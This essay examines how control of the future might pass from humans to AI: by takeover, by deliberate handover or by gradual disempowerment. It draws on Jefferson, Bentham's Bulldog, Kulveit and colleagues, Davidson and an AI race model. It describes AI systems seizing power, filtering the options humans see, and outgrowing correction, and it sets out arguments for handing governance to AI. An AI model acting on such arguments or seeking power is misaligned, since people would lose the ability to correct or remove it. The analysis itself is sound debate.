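In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett says he would be happy to grant unaligned AIs some control of the future, just as he would with human children who don't share his exact values. The comparison seems right in that the same principles apply to AIs and human descendants. We shouldn't override the settled values of someone who can be wronged, except to prevent serious harm, and we shouldn't create beings who will have good reason to resent what we made them into. We should also leave those who come later able to correct us.

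The same principles apply to parents and AI companies, but the facts are very different. If parents could install any creed in an embryo and have a million copies born the next year, we would want at least as many restrictions on them as on AI companies. If an AI grew up over twenty years among hundreds of people, with a temperament that nobody had chosen or could rewrite, its makers would be in much the same position as parents. The difference between shaping a child's values and shaping an AI's is therefore one of degree, though at present it is enormous.

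How far the living may shape a successor's values also depends on how much power the successor will have. A child who rejects the kindness her parents taught her is one unkind person among eight billion, and the others can restrain her. If an AI that governed the world rejected kindness, there might be nobody who could restrain it. The same is true of a human heir to absolute power, and people have long worried more about the education of princes than about the education of other children. This danger is a reason to control a powerful AI's values more tightly than a child's. It is an equally good reason not to give any successor, human or artificial, so much power that nobody could correct a mistake in its education.

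## Does it matter how control passes?

Suppose the successor is as good as anyone could ask for, an AI that is conscious, kind and open to argument. It might come to govern by defeating every army on Earth, by winning a referendum, or because people gradually stopped making decisions for themselves. A century later, the world could be exactly the same in all three cases. Anyone who still cares which of these happens must care about something besides what the successor is like.

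Most of us care how control passes within families. If a forty-year-old woman throws her parents out of their house and changes the locks, the fact that she would have inherited it anyway does not excuse her.

### How one generation gives way to the next

Human generations overlap for decades. The young depend on the old at first, and later the old depend on the young, so each has power over the other for a time. The young also expect to grow old, so a thirty-year-old voter who supports taking pensioners' savings is backing a rule that may one day apply to her. An AI government would not have this reason for restraint, because AIs will never become elderly humans.

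The old also keep their rights until they die. In a country with a stable population and 250 million voters spread evenly between the ages of 20 and 80, today's voters will make up half of the electorate in thirty years, but only because the rest of them will have died. Each survivor will still have one vote in 250 million.

Now suppose the country gives the vote to a million AI systems, and their number doubles every year. They outnumber the human voters after eight years. After twenty there are about a trillion of them, and humans cast roughly 0.02% of the votes. No human has lost the vote, but every living person's vote has become almost worthless. Immigration and population growth dilute votes too, though far more slowly. Ordinary succession reduces a generation's power without much reducing the power of its living members.

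### Jefferson and the claim of the living

Thomas Jefferson gave the best-known argument that each generation is entitled to its turn. In September 1789 he wrote to James Madison from Paris that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use and enjoy a property without ruining it for whoever has it next. Jefferson said the dead have neither powers nor rights over the earth, so they can't bind the living with their debts or laws. He calculated from French mortality tables that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead in about nineteen years, and concluded that every constitution and law naturally expires after that time.

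Madison replied that some debts pay for things that later generations enjoy, such as American independence, and that people who could repeal a law but don't may be tacitly consenting to it. He also feared the upheaval if every law lapsed on schedule. Few countries have followed Jefferson's timetable, but the idea behind it explains why the people of 1500 have no complaint about us, since their turn in control had ended.

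AI systems could not hold the same title to the earth if "the living" means only organisms. But Jefferson was contrasting the living with the dead, who no longer have any use for the earth, and a conscious AI with interests of its own would count as living in that sense. Reading the word narrowly would also be risky, since Jefferson enslaved hundreds of people who were plainly among the living, and he did not treat them as owners of anything.

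Even on the generous reading, conscious AI systems would be entitled only to a share of the world alongside us. Jefferson's generations gain their right to the world as their predecessors die, but AI systems would arrive while humans were still alive and having children, so their arrival wouldn't entitle them to succeed us.

Jefferson's principle also fits AI rulers poorly because they need not die. He assumed that every holder would soon make way for another, but a ruler that can be restored from a backup never has to. The same objection applies to uploads and to people made immortal by medicine. A generation that handed the world to AI for good would also bind all later generations, which Jefferson thought no generation had the right to do. At most, his principle would allow a handover that lapsed after nineteen years unless people renewed it.

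Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, bases humanity's claim to control on history instead. According to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, he argued in a lecture at Harvard in October 2026 that humans should stay in control because they built society and civilisation. In his view, AI systems may join the conversation, but it remains a human one. Having built civilisation gives humans a claim that AI systems lack, at least for now. But most of the builders are dead, so the living can only have inherited their claim, and Hanson would say that AI systems are heirs too. If building civilisation gives a claim to control it, AI systems would also gain a stronger claim as they did more of the building.

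### Four routes compared

Here are the main differences between ordinary succession and the three ways in which power could pass to AI:

| Route | Do people consent? | Harm to the living | Speed | Can humans reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary succession | Nobody asks the old, but the young get a say as they grow up | Little from the succession itself | Decades | The dead can't, but the living can change most of what they inherit |
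| Takeover | No | Probably severe, if people resist | Possibly very fast | Only by defeating the AI, or if it relents |
| Handover | Those who agree to it do | Perhaps only the loss of their say | As fast as people choose | At first, if the terms allow it |
| Gradual disempowerment | To many of the steps, but never to the whole | Anything from none to destitution | Years or decades | Less easily after each step |

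A takeover is the easiest of these transfers to condemn. It overrides the rights of people who have done nothing to lose them, even if the AI then governs well. We likewise seldom excuse human conquerors because they governed well after invading.

The speed of the change matters mostly because people need time to notice mistakes and to retrain or move house. But a slow change can be unfair too. Gradual disempowerment could take as long as ordinary succession and still leave people in a position none of them would have chosen.

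### Losing influence without a seizure

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of that slow route. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The larger reason, in its view, is that these systems have always needed people to do the work. The influence people have through their work is easy to miss because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

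In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of national output, and payments for labour have stayed near 60% for over a century. Firms mostly make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because firms need their work. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, that loop breaks in stages:

1. Firms that keep humans closely involved lose business to firms that don't.
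2. People expect automation, so they and their employers invest less in human skills, which makes automation more attractive.
3. Wages shrink as a share of the economy, and household spending shrinks with them unless governments redistribute on an unprecedented scale.
4. AI systems make more of the decisions about investment, hiring and suppliers, and production follows human wishes less closely.

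People might not notice for some time that they are losing control. In one simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and collapse only shortly before automation is complete. Even after that, people could be rich in absolute terms while controlling a shrinking share of the economy. In a worse scenario, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to buy necessities while the economy grows rapidly.

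Culture has depended on people in a similar way. An ideology that ruined everyone who adopted it would eventually run out of adopters, which set a rough limit on how harmful ideas could become. Once AI systems can write, select and pass on ideas among themselves, ideas can spread without people. Kulveit and colleagues mention "Sydney", the volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the posts and articles entered the training data of later models, some of which readily take on the same character. The harm was slight, but the case shows that a cultural pattern can spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

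States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments that depend on oil revenue instead of taxes tend to be less answerable to their citizens, and the same might happen to a government that depended on taxes from AI companies. Automated police might obey an order to fire on a crowd that human police could refuse. Laws that AI systems draft and interpret could become too complicated for people to use without AI help. Elections might continue but have less and less effect on what governments do.

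Dean Ball makes much the same argument about the state in *These Parchment Barriers*. He quotes David Hume's remark that rulers have nothing to support them but opinion, and warns that autonomous weapons and revenue from data centres could make that remark false.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, culture and the state can worsen one another's problems as well as correct them. Companies that profit from automation can lobby governments and pay for advertising. A remedy in one place can also create a weakness in another. If the state taxes AI profits and gives everyone an income, it solves the immediate economic problem but leaves people dependent on a state that no longer needs them.

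The comparison with oil states is good evidence that dependence matters, but not that nothing else does. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Retired people do little paid work, yet they have considerable political power in most rich democracies because they vote, own property and have children who care about them. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that Norway still needed Norwegians to work and that pensioners live in states run by working people. That is true, so no existing country shows how well votes and property rights hold up when nobody's work is needed. Those protections would not necessarily fail quickly, but there is little reason to rely on them for centuries.

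Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have tried to measure the gradual loss of control to AI. In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), RAND's Benjamin Boudreaux describes a mathematical model of group decision-making and three ways AI could reduce the human part in it. Organisations could automate people out of a decision, they could let AI systems join the deciding group, or an AI could choose which options people see. In the third case, a committee may always pick freely from an AI's shortlist and never learn which options were left out. Boudreaux suggests tracking trends such as how often people override an AI's recommendation and how long they have to decide.

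The problem with this scenario is that people agree to each step for reasons that have nothing to do with the outcome. The lack of a decision to give up control can't be the problem, because nobody decides on ordinary succession either. A manager who lets an AI choose suppliers is consenting to cheaper supplies. If ten million managers do the same, it would be odd to say that humanity has consented to AI rule, just as drivers who each choose the quickest road have not consented to a traffic jam. It would also be wrong to say that anyone forced the managers.

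Ball thinks many people in the AI industry quietly expect this. In *The Silent Consensus*, a Harvard lecture that OpenAI published as his own view, he imagines a company whose AI systems do everything better than people, even people assisted by AI. Human managers only slow the company down, so its owners have every reason to let the AI systems run it. If owners across the economy do the same, humans give up their primacy through competition, whether or not the result is good for them.

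### The case for handing over on purpose

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog agrees that some transfer of power is probably coming and argues that the right kind would be good. The essay, written during a visit to the research organisation Forethought, claims that AI systems could become wiser, more virtuous and faster at making decisions than people, who have a long record of moral catastrophe. It concludes that AIs should make most of the important decisions and keep revising their values as they reflect.

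Before that happens, the essay requires the AI systems to pass six tests:

- *Alignment*: there is strong evidence that they aren't hiding hostile aims.
- *Philosophical aptitude*: they want to find out what is right, and sometimes reach moral views that people don't hold.
- *No lock-in*: they are willing to change their values for good reasons.
- *Coherence*: their preferences are stable otherwise, which the essay doesn't think is true of current models.
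- *Intelligence*: they are immensely better than us at thinking before they take over most decisions.
- *Testing*: they have done well with lower stakes, such as running a company, and then as advisers on bigger questions.

An AI that passed all six of these demanding tests would be a better ruler than most countries have had. But the tests are all about the AI, and none requires the people it will govern to agree. Bentham's Bulldog does describe ways they might agree, for instance because AI advice has taught them how often they are wrong, or because rival groups each expect a wise AI to take their side. This treats consent as one way to bring about the handover, whereas many people would think the handover shouldn't happen without it.

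The omission matters because of how the essay weighs the loss. Bentham's Bulldog borrows a deliberately rough estimate from Bostrom that there could be a quadrillion times as many digital minds as humans, and reckons that handover would benefit billions of beings for every human it disenfranchised. If that benefit outweighs a person's right to take part in government, it would seem to outweigh the person's refusal too. The argument would then support a takeover by the same AI whenever people voted against a handover. Bentham's Bulldog could reply that seizing power is wrong for separate reasons, and most of us would agree, but those reasons would also limit how far the number of beneficiaries can justify a handover.

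#### The comparison with future generations

Bentham's Bulldog compares handing control to AI with passing it to our descendants. Future generations take over most decisions without anyone deliberately choosing to let them, and control might pass to AI just as naturally. We also expect later generations to disagree with us about morality, yet we wouldn't want to lock in our own views to prevent that. So disagreement with an AI is not by itself a reason to keep it from power.

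The second comparison is a good answer to anyone who objects to AI rule merely because an AI would reach different conclusions. The first leaves out what happens to the living. Our grandchildren will govern after we have died or grown old among them, and each of them will have one vote. The AI systems in the essay would outvote or replace people in the middle of their lives. A closer human parallel would be a law that passed all political power to the under-thirties next January. Even if the under-thirties were wiser, most people over thirty would feel that something had been taken from them.

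The essay also compares handover with representative democracy, in which we already let others decide for us. But voters can dismiss their representatives, and the arrangement would be much less attractive if they could do so only once.

#### Votes for AI systems

In the essay's most interesting scenario, digital minds gain control through political rights. If they are conscious and have interests, liberal principles seem to require giving them rights, perhaps including the vote. They could become so numerous that they would then make nearly all the decisions. Bentham's Bulldog regards this as an extension of the liberal tradition, and argues that if there were very many digital minds, the only way to prevent handover would be to disenfranchise them.

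This argument is harder to answer than the one from superior wisdom because it relies on the critics' own principles. Someone who thinks that everybody subject to a government should have a say in it can't simply exempt conscious AI systems. A permanent human veto over a trillion such minds would look much like minority rule.

Equal votes work among humans partly because nobody can quickly create voters. Parents who had children to swing an election would have to wait about eighteen years, and the children might vote the other way. If an AI could copy itself a million times before polling day, or a company could do it for the AI, giving each copy a vote would make equal voting pointless. A legislature would first have to decide whether to count a million identical copies as one citizen or a million.

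Some rights can also be granted without others. Bentham's Bulldog argues that denying someone the vote needn't be a terrible wrong, since we deny it to children and few people object. Children still have strong rights against cruelty and neglect, and AI systems could have such rights without the vote too. But the example can't justify denying capable adults the vote forever, so it supports delaying a decision about AI voting but doesn't settle it. A constitution might instead give humans and AI systems a legislative chamber each, so that neither could pass laws without the other. Large and small American states have equal numbers of senators for a somewhat similar reason.

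Instead of disenfranchising a trillion potential voters, people could decide not to create them. Until these minds exist, humans can decide about the succession without denying anyone a say. But companies might create them for commercial reasons before any parliament has discussed the question.

#### Keeping the solar system

As a compromise, Bentham's Bulldog proposes that humans keep full control of the solar system and a large share of resources, while AI systems use the rest of the universe for whatever is morally best. Most people care a great deal about what happens near Earth and hardly at all about distant galaxies, so each side would get most of what it wanted. Humanity would lose its influence over the rest of the universe but could still run its own affairs, which addresses much of the worry about disempowerment.

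The difficulty is that a population that controlled the resources of a hundred billion stars could take back one more whenever it liked. Humans would govern themselves by permission, as a small country does beside a huge and friendly neighbour. Small countries manage this, often for a long time, but usually with the help of allies or because a war would harm the neighbour. If the AI systems were as trustworthy as the six tests require, the promise might be enough, but it wouldn't protect humans if the systems were less trustworthy than they seemed.

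### The argument over handover in late 2026

By the autumn of 2026, people were publicly arguing about this view, which they called "handoverism". Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes a man at a large AI company who expected an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule everyone permanently. He didn't prefer that outcome, but he saw no alternative once superintelligence arrived, and he feared it less than everybody dying. Ball told Axios that the view was extremely common in AI safety circles, and that people who hold it don't always think a handover would be good. Reports about handoverism often fail to distinguish between expecting a handover, tolerating one and wanting one.

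According to an Axios report summarised in Yeni Safak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, some Anthropic employees associated with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, believe that humans will and should safely hand over authority instead of fighting to keep it. Anthropic disputed this and said that it trains its model Claude to preserve human control.

In a reply on X on 25 November, which NDTV Profit reprinted, Amodei called turning over governance to AI a terrible idea. He wrote that defenders of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. He doubts that, but thinks we shouldn't give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency even if it is true. He thinks this argument against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI".

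This objection applies to the argument that handover would lead to better and quicker decisions. Bentham's Bulldog had already replied that democratic participation may be valuable only because of the decisions it produces. Nobody thinks that people who know nothing about cancer should vote on which treatments to develop, and Magnus Carlsen would play worse chess if a beginner could veto his moves.

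The chess example is less damaging to Amodei's view than it looks. Carlsen and the beginner both want to win, and the rules settle who has won. In politics, people disagree about what counts as winning, and part of the point of a vote is to settle whose aims the government will pursue. Likewise, a patient may refuse a treatment that every doctor recommends, because it is her body. If self-determination matters for its own sake in that case, it can in government too. Amodei takes a firm stand on how much it matters compared with a very large improvement in everyone's life, but doesn't argue for that stand in the post.

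Amodei's argument works less well against giving AI systems the vote. He objects to autocracy because it denies the governed a say. If conscious AI systems were among the governed, the same reasoning would count against humans who ruled them without their consent. His argument therefore applies to an AI that governs humans without their consent, but not to a democracy in which humans and AI systems both vote and the humans are outvoted.

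Amodei also distinguishes AI governing the world, which he opposes, from AI doing particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a drug or writing software, about which he has mixed views. He would be cautious about AI systems that build their successors, and might slow some uses that destroy jobs. The distinction is sensible, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that people lose political power because AI takes over ordinary work. If they are right, governing and ordinary work won't stay separate for long, and someone could sincerely oppose AI government and still help bring it about by automating everything else.

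Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writings, and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders, that he supports handover. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* objects to the word "democratic". It argues that a legitimate process would begin by asking whether to build such AI at all, whereas companies ask the public only how to adjust it. This objection applies equally to Amodei's competitors.

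Those competitors were taking similar positions. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that nobody should be okay with a handover of society to AI. Elon Musk repeated his warning that humans will be like pet Labradors once superintelligence arrives. On 30 November, OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that Altman and Brockman also reject a gradual handover, and that Altman wants companies to guard against both accidental and intended transfers of control.

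Amodei complained that some rival executives repeat slogans about human control without doing anything differently. A limit on capability would be a real change if companies adopted it. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI thinks even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control, and says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender control of the future by building it. The limits would loosen as safety measures improved and as people themselves became more capable.

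Preventing a large gap in ability between AI and humans is a more serious answer to handover than saying that humans should stay in charge, because it deals with the reason they might not. A government that can't understand its AI adviser's reasoning has to follow the advice or ignore it, and ignoring it will often lead to worse results. If the gap is large enough, requiring human approval might be little more than a formality. People who want to avoid every form of handover may therefore have to prevent such a gap, which means persuading or compelling every developer who could create one not to.

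### Can we agree on behalf of people not yet born?

In *Изкуственият интелект може да ни направи по-богати от всякога* (the Bulgarian translation of a New York Times piece), the columnist Ezra Klein imagines Americans choosing whether to give up power by pressing a red button. Pressing it would make China so powerful that Americans could barely follow what was happening at the frontier of science, industry and world politics. In return, they would become richer than ever, with new medicines, cheap energy and no need to work, but they could never get their power back. Klein argues that people who hope for an AI utopia are imagining the same bargain with AI in China's place.

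If the whole world voted on the bargain and 60% of people pressed the button, about 3.2 billion people would lose control of the future against their will. We accept being outvoted in ordinary elections partly because there will be another one. This vote would end meaningful votes, so even a clear majority among the living would have a weaker claim to bind the minority than on almost any other subject. At present nobody has asked even for a majority. Daily Maverick's *When did the rest of us consent to AI?* (2026) quotes the technology critic Tristan Harris as saying that about six people are determining the future of eight billion without their consent.

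The unborn can't vote, but that doesn't make every decision that affects them illegitimate. A couple who emigrate from Italy to Argentina choose a country and a language for their descendants, and we don't think they needed their descendants' permission. The living could do nothing if they needed the consent of people who don't exist yet.

One response is to ask what future people would agree to. Those born under a good AI government might well be pleased with it, as people born under hereditary kings often were with theirs. But if the AI had shaped their schooling and news, it would also have shaped their opinion of it. So although their approval would be some evidence that life was good, it wouldn't do much to show that they'd have chosen the arrangement.

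It seems better to think of the living as trustees, which is close to what Jefferson meant by usufruct. Trustees may make large and even risky decisions for beneficiaries too young to be consulted, but they must not arrange things so that the beneficiaries can never dismiss them or change the policy. The emigrants pass this test, since their grandchildren can move back to Italy or vote in Argentina. A handover would also pass if future people could end it, but a permanent one would fail, however generous its terms, unless permanence were the only way to avoid something much worse, such as extinction. The man Teslo describes seems to think permanence is the only way to avoid such an outcome.

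The non-identity problem makes no difference here. Even if people born after a handover couldn't say it had made them worse off, because they wouldn't have existed without it, they could still object to living under a power they can't remove. That complaint is about their present situation and doesn't require comparing it with another.

### Is AI succession the irreversible kind?

Whether a handover to AI is worth making can depend on whether people can reverse it. Suppose human government produces 50 units of value per generation, while an AI government has a 90% chance of producing 100 and a 10% chance of producing −500. A permanent handover would then produce 40 per generation on average, which is worse than keeping control. But if people could notice a bad AI government and return to human government after one generation, the average over ten generations would be 89.5. Even if their attempt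 to end it had only a 50% chance of working, the average would be about 65, which is still better than keeping control.

Ordinary succession is irreversible in one way, because the dead never return to power, but their decisions can be reversed. Later generations have repealed laws, abolished slavery and revived languages that their grandparents had given up. Someone has always had both the right and the ability to make such changes.

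Bentham's Bulldog doubts that this sets human rule apart. Humans have kept harmful institutions going for a very long time, and people who stay in power may lock in something terrible before they consider handing it over. The essay argues that human power which might later pass to AI isn't obviously safer than AI power which might later pass back to humans. An AI that had passed the test about lock-in might be more willing to change its mind than most governments.

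Human control doesn't necessarily keep the future open. Human tyrannies have so far been vulnerable because tyrants die and because they depend on soldiers and officials who can desert them. Stalin's terror eased within months of his death in 1953, although the system he had run survived him by decades. AI could remove both weaknesses by replacing the soldiers and perhaps by extending the ruler's life. A dictator with a loyal machine army could be as hard to remove as an AI, so human rule could also become permanent.

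Boudreaux gives three reasons why people who had lost control to AI might never regain it. The AI systems would have to agree to give it back, people might no longer have the skills to govern without them, and it would be very costly to remove AI from every institution that relied on it. Under a human dictatorship, the first problem is just as serious, but the second is less serious because the country is still full of people who know how to run a hospital or a power station when the dictator falls.

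Skills are also the weak point in the safeguard that Bentham's Bulldog suggests, a legal process something like a constitutional convention, through which humans could take back control if the handover had come too early. Such a process works in an ordinary state because the people who use it can staff the government immediately. If two generations had passed since anyone managed an electricity grid without AI, humans might vote to take back control and have no practical way to do it. Keeping the right usable would mean spending some money to train people in work that AI did better, for an emergency that might never come. Airlines already do something similar when they require pilots to practise flying by hand.

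## What do arms-race analogies show about the choice of successor?

Companies and governments that want humans to stay in charge are hurrying to build very powerful AI anyway, largely because they fear what a rival would do with it. They often call this an arms race. Someone who expects to lose such a race may have to choose between an artificial successor and a human enemy, rather than between AI and our own great-grandchildren.

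People use "arms race" for at least three kinds of contest. Human teams race each other to build AI first. Humans and AIs might arm against each other, as two hostile countries do. Evolving populations, human or artificial, keep finding new ways to exploit their competitors. In a race to build AI, "we" means a company or a country, but in a war against AI it means the whole human species, and people arguing about successors easily switch from one meaning to the other.

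### The race between builders

The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two "barely controlled" races, one between a handful of companies and one between the United States and China. He thinks shortages of chips, electricity, engineers and capital could slow them, as could public anger about data centres. He does not include American regulation because there is so little of it.

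Neither race is easy to leave. An opinion piece in The Indian Express, *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems*, explains that a company may lose ground if it holds back a product for safety and a competitor doesn't, and that governments face the same problem with each other.

After their Washington summit in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel as fierce competition tests room* reports that the two countries also plan a channel for warning each other about dangerous incidents. In Shenzhen in November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should take part in major military decisions involving AI, though neither side has explained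 how this will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

None of this slows development. An analysis in The Brussels Times, *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, suggests one reason. Dario Amodei called for a slower pace, but also for tighter export controls to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible". China would have had to accept staying behind in a slower race, and its foreign ministry dismissed the idea as fearmongering.

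### Why racers cut corners

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of such a race:

- Each of *n* teams has a level of skill, *c*, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and *µ*.
- Each team chooses its safety precautions, *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
- Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI.
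- The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is *enmity*, the degree to which a team dislikes a rival's victory. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who succeeds, and a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how skilled any team is, including itself. If one team reduces its precautions by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*µ*. It gains *se* by winning instead of a rival, because the rival's AI would have worked only with probability *s*. But the team would have won one race in *n* anyway, and its AI is now more dangerous in those cases, an expected loss of ε/*n*. The expected gain and loss balance when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). The chance of disaster is then 1 − *µ*/(*en*),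 or zero if *µ* is at least *en*.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when each team knows its own skill, and when every team knows everyone's. With *µ* set at 1, so that the widest possible gap in skill matters as much as the whole range of precautions, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows anyone's skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
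|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

As expected, danger rises with enmity and, in these cases, with the number of teams. More surprisingly, it also rises when teams know their own or each other's skill. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so does a leader that can see a rival close behind. When everyone's skill is public, the leader's precautions equal its lead divided by the enmity, *e*. With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.1, precautions are 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%.

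VOA cites Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, as saying that the United States leads the AI race but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a bigger lead would make the United States more careful, which supports Amodei's case for export controls. But if the controls also make each country more afraid of the other's victory, some or all of that benefit disappears. Armstrong and colleagues would rather reduce enmity directly, by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

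### When the weapon can inherit

In the model, a disaster has a value of 0 to everybody. That fits a nuclear war. If the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed each other in 1962, the leftover missiles could not have governed the world. But an AI that escaped its makers' control might run a civilisation, and people who think well of artificial successors won't value that at 0.

We can add this to the model by giving an AI takeover a value of *v*. A team then loses *e* if a human rival wins and 1 − *v* if an AI takes over. Its willingness to take risks depends only on the ratio of these losses, so we can replace *e* with *e*/(1 − *v*), as long as the team still thinks a takeover is no better than a rival's victory. If *v* is 0.5, the effective enmity doubles. Two teams with an enmity of 0.5 that don't know their own or each other's skill would then behave like the sworn enemies in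 the second row of the table, and the chance of takeover would rise from zero to 50%.

A simpler case shows the same thing. Suppose that if you are cautious, your rival will finish first, with a 10% risk that its AI takes over. If you rush, you and your rival each win half of the races that a human wins, but the risk of takeover rises to 30%. The two policies are worth:

Caution: 0.9(1 − *e*) + 0.1*v*

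Rushing: 0.7(1 − *e*/2) + 0.3*v*

Rushing is better if *e* is greater than about 0.36(1 − *v*). Someone with an enmity of 0.3 who thinks an AI takeover would be worthless should be cautious, because caution is worth 0.63 and rushing 0.595. If they think a takeover would be worth 0.5, they should rush, because caution is then worth 0.68 and rushing 0.745. The largest takeover risk they would accept in order to rush rises from about 26% to about 49%.

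So people who think better of AI successors have more reason to race, even if they aren't successionists and would much prefer humans to stay in control. They need only regard an AI takeover as a tolerable second-best and still care which humans win. A consistent Larry Page, who minded neither a human rival nor a machine winning, would have an enmity near 0, so enmity would give him no reason to hurry.

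Loyalty to the human species has the opposite effect. It lowers *v*, because an AI isn't human, and it should also lower *e*, because the rivals are human. Someone who put humanity first would therefore be among the most reluctant to race. National loyalty, however, raises *e*. Politicians who speak of defending humanity by beating China or America are appealing to both loyalties.

The value *v* must be that of the AI that would actually take over. If a race went wrong, that AI would be one whose makers had skimped on safety and then lost control of it.

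### Is a human usurper any better?

The example also needs a value for the rival's victory. Most discussions of AI risk assume that any human ruler would be better than an AI that seized power. Davidson (2025) doubts this in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a research note for Forethought. He takes the risk of an AI takeover seriously but tentatively leans towards thinking that a takeover by a person or small group would be worse.

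Davidson starts by comparing the average person with the average AI. Evolution favoured selfishness when people could get away with it, and everyday life often still rewards it. Developers can watch an AI much more closely than anyone watches a child, and can try to reward only good behaviour. He finds current models nicer, more patient and more honest than most people.

But the fair comparison is between AIs that would seize power and people who would, since the average AI and the average person don't. Davidson admits that this comparison counts against AI. We know roughly how human values vary, whereas an AI's values might turn out to be almost anything, so the worst AIs could be much worse than the worst people.

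This could reverse the ranking. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 90% of AIs would rule well, compared with 70% of people. Suppose also that, given the chance, 1% of the good AIs and 50% of the bad ones would seize power, because the training failures that make an AI rule badly also tend to make it seize power. Among people, 1% of the good and 5% of the bad would seize power. Then only 15% of AI usurpers would rule well, compared with 32% of human usurpers, even though AIs are better on average.

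Davidson replies that whether someone seizes power depends mostly on whether they respect other people's rights and the law, and less on what they ultimately want. A takeover would show that developers had failed to make the AI accept correction, but they might still have given it decent aims. In the example, if 20% of the good AIs would also seize power, 78% of AI usurpers would rule well.

Human usurpers would also be unrepresentative of humanity. Davidson expects them to be unusually self-obsessed and ruthless, and says that people, unlike AIs with merely alien values, may be cruel out of sadism or revenge. He allows that a dictator with total security and limitless wealth would have fewer reasons to hurt anyone. He also worries that developers will increasingly train AI on automated tasks that reward only completion. An AI whose main goal was to finish projects on time might do little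 of value with the universe.

Commenting on the LessWrong version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one reader objected that Davidson underestimates how much we could infer about an AI from its takeover. Training often gives neural networks goals quite different from the intended ones. An AI that seized power would plainly be misaligned, and many of the goals it might have would lead to human extinction, which hardly any competent human wants.

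Another reader answered that no human has ever had enough power to test this. Hitler needed other people's cooperation, but if he could have replaced anyone on Earth with a machine he preferred, he might have killed nearly everybody. The first reader thought that even then, a world with survivors would be far better than one without, because the survivors might eventually build something better. The first reader added that beyond their physical needs, people mostly want things that involve other people, whether that is to be loved or to make everyone cower. The second reader replied that a dictator might find AIs better company.

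The possibility of recovery is the best reason to prefer the human usurper, though this reason is weaker if AI can keep a dictatorship in place forever. Even if Davidson is right about usurpers, we can't simply use his ranking to set *e* for a rival country, because if a Chinese or American project won the race, power might pass to a lone tyrant or to a state with hundreds of millions of citizens and at least some people able to restrain its leader.

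It matters that he doesn't overstate the case, because its consequences are drastic. Armstrong and colleagues set aside enmities above 1, at which a team would rather have a disaster than see its rival succeed. But a team can have the same preference at lower enmities if *v* is high enough. In the example, someone with an *e* of 0.8 and a *v* of 0.5 values a rival's victory at 0.2, less than an AI takeover. Even the certainty of a takeover would not persuade that person to be cautious and let the rival win.

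Another commenter on the LessWrong post suggested comparing worlds where alignment barely fails with worlds where it barely succeeds, since a bit more work could change the outcome in those cases. An AI from a near miss is more likely to have kept some human values than one from a complete failure, so *v* is higher for near misses. Racers who cut corners therefore lose less in those cases than they would if every takeover were by a paperclip-maker.

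### A race that nobody wins

In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), the physicist Max Tegmark rejects the idea that the values of whoever wins the AI race will prevail. In an ordinary arms race, he says, the winner ends up better off than the loser. He calls the competition to build AI that can do essentially all mental work a "suicide race", because he expects such AI to arrive before anyone knows how to control it. If he is right, both sides lose as soon as either builds it.

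Tegmark criticizes a strategy that Amodei called the *entente*, in which a coalition of democracies would build powerful AI quickly, gain military superiority, and share the benefits with countries that joined it. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently ahead. Tegmark thinks the strategy would make China race too, and that both sides would then neglect safety.

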